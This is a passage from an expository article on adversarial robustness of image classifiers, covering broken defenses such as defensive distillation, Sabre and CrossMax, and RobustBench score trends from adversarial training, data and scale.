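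The original attack used the gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax could not stop it directly. But it treated every change in a logit as equally important. If a class's logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability stays practically zero, whereas a fall from 10 to 0 in the leading class can change the prediction. The attack could therefore reject a useful pixel because of its effect on a class whose probability was practically zero. It still usually succeeded against ordinary networks, but the larger logits of a distilled network made this problem worse.

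Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax and used the gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also simplified the rule for choosing which pixels to change. With these changes, the attack succeeded against distilled networks in 96.4% of attempts on MNIST and changed 36.4 pixels on average, a little under 5% of the image. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels. The comparison gave no evidence that distillation helped, though Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that it was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

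The same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also withstood FGSM. This did little to answer the objection, because FGSM follows the loss gradient, which a saturated softmax can reduce to zero. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel conceded that their defense "can now be evaded" and proposed a variant meant to fix its weaknesses.

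### Ten detectors

When adversarial examples proved hard to classify correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to tell altered images from natural ones. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to look for statistical traces of an attack. The other four used different statistical tests, or blurred or randomized the input.

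Carlini and Wagner evaluated ten detectors, considering three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows the method but lacks the trained detector, and one who has full access to it. Even against the first, six of the detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed.

Grosse and colleagues proposed a detector that adds an extra class for adversarial examples to the classifier and trains the network to use it. The retrained network caught 98.5% of MNIST attacks prepared on the original network. But when Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the retrained network, it succeeded on every image, and the average ℓ2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

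Gong and colleagues kept the detector as a separate network, so the attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an extra class, whose score was

$$(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Here Z_F are the classifier's logits and Z_D is the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags an image. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 10. The extra class scores 15 if Z_D is 0.5, so the merged classifier rejects the image, but only 5 if Z_D is −0.5, so the image keeps its ordinary class. Any image that the merged classifier assigns to an ordinary class has therefore also passed the detector, so an ordinary attack on the merged classifier can fool both networks at once. This attack succeeded on every image, with an average change of 2.31.

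Carlini and Wagner chose a mostly linear loss function for their attack because no single constant for weighting the loss works well if the loss varies too much during the search. They warn that the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much more robust than it is.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples. Against an attacker with full access, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the detectors from Grosse's and Gong's groups caught 70% of attacks but also rejected 40% of unaltered images, though neither group had claimed that its detector worked on that dataset. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the differences detectors found between adversarial and natural images came from the particular attacks used, rather than from a basic property of adversarial examples, as researchers had thought.

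### From untested defenses to badly tested ones

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely, including thermometer encoding, which represents pixel values as rows of ones and zeros. They only partially broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which uses an image generator. The two defenses that did not rely on masked gradients both used adversarial training.

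Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses in 2020, most of which had been published with an unsuitable adaptive evaluation. The 0.16% in the table above is for k-winners-take-all, the defense by Xiao and colleagues with the jagged loss surface. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of every defense. One group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

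In 2022, Francesco Croce, Sven Gowal and colleagues tested nine defenses that adapt to each image, for instance by optimizing the image or the network's internal values before classification. RobustBench excludes most such defenses. None of the nine was significantly more robust than a good fixed model, and some were less robust than the model they were built on, even though every prediction took more computation.

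### Sabre and the reversed step

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini played a recorded demonstration of how easily a recent defense could fail. Using code from the defense's developers, he showed a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% clean accuracy. He then ran the attack that came with the code, which was meant to increase the classifier's loss, but accuracy on a subset of the images rose to 100%.

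Carlini then changed the sign before the step size α in the PGD formula from plus to minus, a one-character change that made each step of the attack decrease the loss instead of increasing it. Accuracy fell to about 5%. He admitted that minimizing the loss makes no sense as an attack, but reasoned that if one direction made the classifier better, the opposite direction was worth trying.

He didn't name the defense in the talk, but the details match *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), which filters an image's frequencies and reconstructs the image before classifying it. *Sabre* appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security.

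In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini traced the problem to a bug in Sabre's evaluation code. The code applied BPDA, which substitutes a stand-in gradient, to the filtering step. BPDA is meant for steps with no usable gradient, but the attacker could differentiate this one. Changing one line so that the attack used the real gradient lowered Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. A badly wrong stand-in gradient would also explain why the attack worked better in reverse.

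Diallo and Patras replied that the code they had released was incomplete. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) reports that their new version added a component, not mentioned in their paper, that rounds pixel values. This time, the attack did need BPDA to get past the rounding, but the evaluation code left it out. Carlini added it in one line and broke the defense again. A third version arrived in late May 2024 with about 300 lines of code changed, and he broke it by disabling a single line.

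Diallo and Patras said they had left the extra component out of the paper for lack of space and because it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini's objection is hard to answer because the paper should have described the component if the defense needs it, and the original version should have survived his first attack if it doesn't.

Carlini also disagreed with Diallo and Patras about a figure in their paper that showed 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% with one. Diallo and Patras argued that the defense removes noise from the input, which improves accuracy. Carlini pointed out that, if so, leaving the images unchanged would be a stronger attack than the one they had used. Robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy only if the attack is too weak.

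The paper contained another impossible result, an accuracy above 60% on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same grey square, which limits any classifier to about 10%. Reviewers could have caught both problems without running any code. Carlini found a similar case in a paper from the same conference a year earlier. It reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel value by 2.5, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

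Carlini wrote that hundreds of people could now break such defenses, and he was surprised so few tried. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one at a top security conference before he did.

### Ensemble everything everywhere: the defense

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a three-part defense that seemed to match or beat the best models on RobustBench without adversarial training. They later presented the paper, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. They described the defense as a step toward aligning machine vision with human vision, and Fort has argued that the whole problem is a small version of AI alignment.

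The first changes the input to imitate human vision, in which constant tiny eye movements produce a stream of slightly different views of an object. The defense shrinks a 32×32 picture to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, enlarges these copies back to full size, and stacks them with the original, so the network receives 12 channels instead of the usual three. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour.

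The second part uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a linear classifier to each layer of an ordinary network and then attacked the network's final prediction. When an altered picture of a dog came out as a car, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still labelled it a dog. Attacks aimed at early, middle or late layers mostly failed to fool the classifiers on the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan concluded that a combination of all the layers would be harder to fool. But each attack targeted only one layer, so the experiments provide little evidence about attacks on all the layers at once.

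The third part, CrossMax, combines the layers' predictions. If the defense averaged the layers' scores (logits), an attacker could raise one layer's score for a wrong class until it outweighed all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan borrowed an idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. It then predicts the class with the greatest third-highest score.

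In this made-up example, an attacker has altered a picture of a dog and fooled the last two of five layers. Each cell gives the scores for dog, cat and car.

| Layer | Logits | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, 0, −2 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −1, −3 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 0, −2, −1 | 0, −1, −1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 9 | −8, −9, 0 | −8, −8, 0 |
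| 5 | 0, 0, 12 | −12, −12, 0 | −12, −11, 0 |
| **Combined** | **Average: 2.2, 1.0, 5.0** | | **Third-highest: 0, −1, −1** |

With a plain average, the prediction is "car". With CrossMax, it is "dog", because three layers still favour it.

CrossMax also makes the gradient much less useful. Apart from the maximum scores that CrossMax subtracted, car's final score of −1 comes from layer 3, so its gradient contains almost no information about how to fool layers 1 and 2. As the attacker changes the image, a different layer may supply the third-highest score, and the gradient then changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted the rule to hinder attackers in this way, but it also interferes with the attacks that researchers use to measure robustness.

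CrossMax's developers considered gradient masking. In an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, CrossMax gave 22% robust accuracy at 4/255, while leaving out or reordering its subtractions gave at most 4%. They ran a similar comparison on the full defense and took the results as confirmation that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients. But such a comparison shows only that the standard attack does worse against one version of the rule, not whether the adversarial examples are gone or the attack has stopped finding them.

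### The claimed scores

The highest scores came from combining three copies of the defense. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested them at 8/255 with AutoAttack's setting for randomized models, which runs two versions of APGD and averages the gradients over the randomness. The table also gives the accuracy left after both attacks, which they listed separately, and the best RobustBench score at the time.

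| Dataset | Adversarial training | Claimed robust accuracy | Left after both attacks | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 71.88% | 68.75% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Light | 78.13% | 72.65% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 48.16% | 37.32% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Light | 51.28% | 43.04% | 42.67% |

The claimed figures are higher than the accuracy left after both attacks, apparently because the altered images were run through the model again, and with fresh noise it classified some of them correctly. The claimed figures would be a clear record. By AutoAttack's usual, stricter count, in which one successful attack on an image counts as a failure, only the CIFAR-100 model with adversarial training was ahead of the leaderboard, by 0.37 points. It isn't obvious which count is fairer for a randomized model.

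The CIFAR-10 scores also came from only 128 images, so each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The claimed 4.4-point lead could therefore be due to chance, even if the attack had been strong enough.

Still, there were reasons to take the defense seriously. It kept a clean accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10, its claimed robustness was high but not implausible, and an attack starting from a blank image produced recognizable objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesized that models are robust if attacks on them typically look meaningful to people.

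### The attack, its error and the correction

Christian Schlarmann, Croce and Hein posted a public comment titled "Robustness evaluation seems invalid" on the paper, with one form of the attack. At about the same time, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that they had reduced the defense's accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Both figures were wrong because the attack had exceeded its own perturbation limit. Schlarmann later joined Zhang's group for the corrected version, which they published under a new title.

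The group used the official code to train a version of the defense for each dataset. The CIFAR-10 results below include the correction.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Adding transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Adding gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| Adding further tuning on the complete defense | 11.3% |
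| Final corrected attack | 10.9% |

Ordinary PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped it cope with the noise. Accuracy dropped most when the images were prepared on a surrogate model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax. If CrossMax had removed adversarial examples, images that fooled the surrogate should mostly have stopped working once CrossMax was restored.

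Averaging the gradients over the randomness improved the attack by another 5 points. The attack still failed on some images because the simplified model and the real defense classified them differently. The attackers therefore ran further PGD steps on these nearly successful images against the complete defense. The gradients through CrossMax had been of little use at the start of the search, but they worked well enough once an image was close to being misclassified. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 34.6% under PGD and to about 14% under the final corrected attack.

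The first version repeated the last stage incorrectly, measuring each PGD run's limit from the previous run's output. A pixel value of 60 could rise to 68 in the first run, 76 in the second and 84 in the third. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two runs and 30.5/255 after four. In one example the change reached 83/255, which is easily visible.

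Fort had tried to reproduce the attack while checking the size of every change, and his results didn't match. He found the cause in the attackers' private code before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. The first author agreed with him on December 10, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, apologized publicly two days later. Fort calculated that 20 rounds could produce changes 20 times the limit, while the corrected report gives a factor of ten.

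With the limit enforced, the attack still broke the models trained from the released code. The correction raised the final accuracy by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. That is a large error for a paper about faulty evaluations, but much smaller than the remaining drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. The attackers tested 100 images and averaged the results over ten runs to account for the model's randomness. With so few images, the true CIFAR-10 accuracy under this attack could plausibly be between about 6% and 19%, still far below 61.8%.

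Fort maintained that the defense had meaningful robustness. He ran his own attack within the limit on a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the network, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That is higher than the attackers' 14%, but they tested a different model. His figure is also an upper bound, as is every score from an attack. If the real figure is close to 20%, the stronger version has less than half of its claimed robustness and is well behind the best adversarially trained model, which scores 42.67%.

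He also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of classes. They mostly agreed with the model's labels, which were "road" for a picture of a house and "mountain" for a picture of a sea. If people really see a different object, the correct label has changed and the picture is no longer an adversarial example. But two selected pictures can't show how often this happens, and a short list of classes makes it easier to accept the wrong one.

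Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the adversarially trained models or the code to train them, so the highest claimed scores, 78% and 51%, remain untested by anyone outside the original team. These scores deserve little confidence because they come from the same kind of AutoAttack test that overstated the robustness of the released models. The adversarial training may well add some real robustness, though, because it usually does.

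Zhang and colleagues noted that the defense mostly combined ideas that had failed before, such as random changes to the input and voting among layers. They didn't think this was reason to dismiss it, since adversarial training also grew out of ideas that researchers had tried and wrongly abandoned. But they argued that a new defense without a mathematical guarantee now needs unusually strong evidence. They also saw other uses for the multi-resolution input, such as generating images and creating attacks that transfer to large models like GPT-4.

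### Automated breaks since 2025

Some more recent breaks have come from automated attacks, such as those by the language-model agents Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025. As agents improve, lists of published breaks will probably include a smaller share of the defenses that have failed.

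## What raised the scores and where they stand

Nearly every model that kept a high score after re-evaluation used adversarial training. Since 2017, researchers have raised the scores mainly by changing the training loss, adding training images and using larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy had risen from 44.04% to 73.71% by 2024. Researchers have since reported higher figures, but the models behind them have either failed under an adaptive attack or not yet been tested with one by an outside group.

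### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as low as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Nobody can solve the attacker's inner maximization or the developer's outer minimization exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between approximate solutions to the two. In each training step, the developer takes a small batch of labelled images, holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on every image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps. The developer then takes a small gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using their original labels. The next batch needs a fresh attack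 because the network has changed.

The linear classifier from earlier sections shows how adversarial training changes what a model learns. It gave a picture of a cat a score of 0.5, which counts as correct, but the best attack lowered the score by ε‖w‖₁, or 0.96, to −0.46, which counts as wrong. Ordinary training would use the original score, but adversarial training uses the score after the attack, so it keeps changing the weights until the original score exceeds ε‖w‖₁. One way to do this is to shrink the thousands of small weights that help the attacker more than they help the classifier.

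The weight update treats the attacked image as fixed, although the best attack changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, justifies this when the attack has found the true maximum, because a tiny change in the weights then affects the worst-case loss only through the loss at that image. PGD finds an approximate maximum, so the strength of the attack limits how well the method works.

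Adversarial training also takes more compute than ordinary training. With seven attack steps, each weight update needs eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

### A loss that separates two kinds of error

A classifier can fail the benchmark on an image by getting the unaltered image wrong, or by getting it right and then changing its answer under attack. The network from Mądry and colleagues fails on 55.96% of the CIFAR-10 test images, 12.86% in the first way and 43.10% in the second.

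In 2019, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues built a training loss called TRADES around this split:

$$L(f(x),\,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to penalize the network if its output changes when the image is altered within the budget. The developer chooses β, and a larger value puts more weight on stability.

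RobustBench gives the TRADES model a robust accuracy of 53.08%, nine points above the model from Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. TRADES raised the first kind of error to 15.08% and cut the second to 31.84%. (Its developers used a budget of 0.031, very slightly below 8/255.)

The TRADES loss may explain only part of the improvement. In 2020, Leslie Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks overfit badly, with robust accuracy on test images peaking and then falling as training continues. By stopping training near the peak, they reached 53.42% without it, although their network was twice as wide.

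### More images and larger networks

Overfitting suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for learning robustness, though they are enough for high clean accuracy. Yair Carmon and colleagues tested this in 2019. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label 500,000 similar pictures from the web, and ran adversarial training on both sets. Some of the guessed labels were wrong, but robust accuracy reached 59.53% and clean accuracy rose to 89.69%.

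By November 2020, a model by Sven Gowal and colleagues ranked first in an early RobustBench table, with 65.87%. It combined extra images with a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers that are 16 times wider than in a basic design. The computation per image grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width.

Extra real images are hard to find for most datasets, so researchers began to generate synthetic ones. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, can learn from the CIFAR-10 training images and then produce any number of new ones. RobustBench does not count these as extra data. Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues used a million generated images in 2021, and Gowal and colleagues used 100 million later that year. Zekai Wang and colleagues switched to a better diffusion model in 2023 and reached 70.69% with 50 million.

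The current RobustBench table contains several pairs of models that differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them gives an estimate of how much each change affected the score. When the two models come from different papers, they also differ in some training details.

| Change | Network | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding real extra images | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.73 |
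| Larger network, no extra images | 34-20 to 70-16 | 56.82% | 57.14% | 0.32 |
| Larger network, with extra images | 28-10 to 70-16 | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.11 |
| 100 million generated images instead of 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% | 2.65 |
| 20 million images from a better generator instead of 100 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 67.31% | 3.93 |
| A newer loss, with the same number of generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.73% | 0.42 |

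Making the network larger helped little when it was trained on only the original 50,000 images, but added about three points when it was trained on more. Using better images raised scores more than increasing their number a hundredfold. The 2024 loss function in the last row, by Jiequan Cui and colleagues, added less than half a point. New loss functions mattered most in the early years, and since 2019 most of the improvement has come from data and scale.

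Smaller design choices also help. ShengYun Peng and colleagues adjusted the layout of a WideResNet-70-16 in 2023 and reached 71.07%. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the curvature of the activation function, the simple nonlinear step that a network applies to each value between layers. Robust accuracy peaked when the function's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, across two architectures, two datasets and three methods of adversarial training. Networks with less curvature were too close to linear to learn well, and those with more generalized worse.

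### The record on CIFAR-10

In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 with 300 million generated images. Its score of 73.71% is the highest on RobustBench once adaptive attacks are taken into account. The main steps since 2017 are below. Scores for models older than AutoAttack come from later tests.

| Date | Model by | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
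| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | New loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | Unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Larger network, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | Mixing parts of training images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
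| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Changes to the network's layout | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated images, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best score rose by almost 22 points in roughly the first three years and by less than 8 in the next four. The leading model still changes its answer under attack on about 20% of the test images, compared with the 6% it gets wrong without an attack.

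### MeanSparse and the disputed first place

A modified version of the Bartoldson model sometimes appears at the top of this table. In June 2024, Sajjad Amini and colleagues released MeanSparse, an operation added to networks after adversarial training. They added it to the Bartoldson model, which raised the AutoAttack score to 75.28%.

MeanSparse compares each value output by an activation function with that feature's average over the training images, and replaces the value with the average if the two are close enough. If a feature averages 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2, values of 0.4 and 0.65 both become 0.5, while 0.9 stays the same. Amini and colleagues reasoned that these small variations give the classifier little information about the picture but carry much of the attacker's change.

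This operation has a slope of zero for every value near the average, like the rounding defense in the section on gradient masking, and the remedy is the same. Under APGD with BPDA, which substitutes a usable slope, the model's robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than before MeanSparse was added.

Scores also dropped on the RobustBench tracks for CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ℓ2 perturbations.

| Track | Original model | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known score |
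|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (Bartoldson model) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (Peng model) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In all five cases, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score by one to three points, but each MeanSparse model's lowest known score is below the original model's. The drop was small because the underlying networks are robust from adversarial training. The apparent gain came entirely from a weaker test, which AutoAttack's warning flag did not detect.

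*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026 using the AutoAttack column, so it still named MeanSparse the most robust model on CIFAR-10. Anyone quoting a record from RobustBench has to check which of its two robustness columns the number came from.

In an earlier case, from 2021, a defense that added a differential-equation block to the Rebuffi model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial images prepared on the original Rebuffi model lowered its score to 64.20%, about two points below the original model's score. Without this second test, the defense would have held the record until 2024.

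### ImageNet and CIFAR-100

ImageNet scores started lower and rose faster. They use the smaller budget of 4/255, so they are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10. In the tables from Croce and colleagues, a ResNet-50 from October 2019 has a robust accuracy of 29.22%. The best model of 2020 reached 38.14%, and the best of 2022 reached 47.60%. In February 2023, Chang Liu and colleagues reached 59.56% with Swin-L, a large transformer (the type of network behind modern language models, adapted to images).

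Newer architectures and training methods explain much of this rise. A ResNet-50 scored 34.96% in 2020. In 2023, ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of about the same size, scored 49.46% after longer training with heavier random changes to the images. Larger versions from the same project scored 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%. Extra data played almost no part, as ImageNet already has over a million training images and Bunzel counts only one of the 30 robust models as having used more.

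After February 2023, the best ImageNet score rose by only 0.12 points, to 59.68%. The top CIFAR-100 score has not risen since 2023, when a model also by Wang and colleagues reached 42.66%, up from 36.88% in October 2020. Scores on all three datasets therefore plateaued at about the same time, but at very different levels.

### Scaling laws and a possible ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. They used these laws to choose a more efficient combination of the three. One of their smaller models, a WideResNet-82-8, scores 71.59%, slightly more than the previous record. By the rough rule above, it needs about 70% less computation per image than a WideResNet-70-16.

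The same laws predict that further scaling will bring slow gains and that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. To investigate why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best model. From this small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some changes within the budget alter what the picture shows and therefore its correct label. On this estimate, the leading model has about 16 points left to gain, rather than the 26 that separate it from a perfect score.

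Their two models also give a rough idea of how much computation higher scores require. The WideResNet-94-16 needs about 4.6 times as much computation per image as the WideResNet-82-8 and scores 2.1 points higher. If each further 4.6-fold increase added another 2.1 points, a network would need about 90 times as much computation as the larger model to reach 80%, and more than 100,000 times as much to reach 90%. Two models are too few for a reliable trend, and the gains would probably shrink as the scores rose, so the real requirement could be higher still. Habibi and colleagues likewise conclude from the scaling study that more computation alone is unlikely to close the gap to human robustness and that progress will need better training algorithms and architectures.

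### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually report a model's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy on the same images. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 robust models on four RobustBench tracks, subtracting an ordinary model's accuracy from each robust model's clean accuracy. He used several choices of ordinary model, and the table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for two of those choices.

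| Track | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 (30 models) |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the gap to the best ordinary model also reflects differences in architecture and data. However, the last column covers fewer models, since many of the architectures have no published accuracy from ordinary training. The best ImageNet model in the comparison, CoCa, has an accuracy of 91.0% and was trained on billions of images outside ImageNet. Bunzel also computed the gap using only models that had no extra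 data, but the best score in that group is again 91.0%, probably because the public listing he relied on labelled CoCa wrongly. He warns that the listing's labels are imperfect.

The most robust models lose less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, which Bunzel ranks first, has a clean accuracy of 93.60%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.50%. The Bartoldson model is 5.8 points below it. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models are 21 points behind on average. The largest gap, almost 55 points, is for a small CIFAR-10 network trained so that a verifier could prove its robustness. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, and its certified accuracy of 32.24% is only 0.4 points below its accuracy under attack.

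Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some of the accuracy lost in making a classifier robust is unavoidable. A made-up example similar to theirs shows how. A classifier must distinguish two classes using one strong feature and 3,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and indicates the correct class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted by 0.06 toward the correct class. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.95% of the time.

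An attacker who can change every feature by 0.12 can shift the average of each weak feature to 0.06 in the wrong direction, which makes the first classifier wrong 99.95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.12 cannot turn +1 into −1. To correct the other 5%, the classifier would have to let the weak features override the strong one, and the attacker could then use them to override the strong feature when it was right.

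Real images may contain many such weak features, but people recognize the images accurately and are hardly affected by small changes, so the example does not prove that classifiers must lose clean accuracy to become robust. The historical trend is also encouraging, since the leading model's clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points between 2017 and 2024 while its robust accuracy rose by almost 30. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models also rose, from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

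Combining two networks recovers some of the lost clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, by Yatong Bai and colleagues, mixes the predictions of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. A robust classifier tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack, so the system can rely on the ordinary classifier mostly when the robust one is unsure. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the top model on that track. The robust accuracy of MixedNUTS comes from an adaptive version of AutoAttack.

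### A higher claim from outside the leaderboard

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported that a network trained without any adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100, both well above the best RobustBench scores. The network stores its intermediate results in oscillators, each a point on a circle. At every update, an oscillator turns in a direction that depends on the image and on neighbouring oscillators, so a disturbance that affects only a few of them may die out. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

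The oscillators start in random positions, so Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's setting for randomized models. They note that the result cannot be compared directly with RobustBench scores. They also ran PGD with up to 100 steps, the gradient-free Square Attack, and a transfer attack using images prepared on a ResNet-50.

All of these are standard attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense also did well under AutoAttack, and attack images prepared on a simplified copy of the defense hurt it most. A ResNet-50 has no oscillators and is a much poorer substitute. The best earlier result that Habibi and colleagues cite under the same protocol is 71.29% for DiffPure, a form of diffusion purification, which has done badly in later tests.

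Some details make the claim more plausible. The default network has three blocks with three updates each, so gradients pass through only nine updates and are less likely to vanish than in a long loop. The oscillators alone scored 64.98%, while the same prediction task on a standard ResNet gave almost no robustness, so the two parts do not simply add noise that blocks any attack. But when the researchers gave each oscillator four dimensions instead of two, robustness fell sharply even though clean accuracy improved. Two-dimensional oscillators could be suppressing small changes, or they could just happen to obstruct the attack.

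Habibi and colleagues also built versions with fixed starting positions. A good first step would be to test one of these with the full AutoAttack, and then with an attack on a simplified copy. Until an outside group has tested the defense, 76.63% is an upper bound from a test that has badly overestimated the robustness of similar defenses, and 73.71% remains the better figure to quote.

### Why the scores stopped rising

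RobustBench's newest models date from 2024, perhaps because the problem has become harder, training has become too expensive, or researchers have lost interest.

There is good evidence that returns are diminishing, but no one has yet reached a limit. Bartoldson and colleagues needed six times as many generated images and a larger network to gain 2.6 points over the previous record, and their scaling laws predict worse returns from here. Their ceiling of about 90% cannot have stopped progress, because the best model is still 16 points below it. The wide gap between 42.66% on CIFAR-100 and 73.71% on CIFAR-10 also suggests that something other than mislabelled pictures is limiting the models.

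The cost of training probably slows the search for better methods more than it prevents anyone from setting a record with existing ones. Habibi and colleagues estimate that training the record model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A modern data-center GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about a month for 10²¹, so a company could easily pay for several such runs. Training is more of a burden for a university group that wants to compare many ideas. Yu and colleagues trained 150 versions of a small network for their main experiment but had enough compute for only one run of each, so they could not measure how much of the difference between two versions was due to chance.

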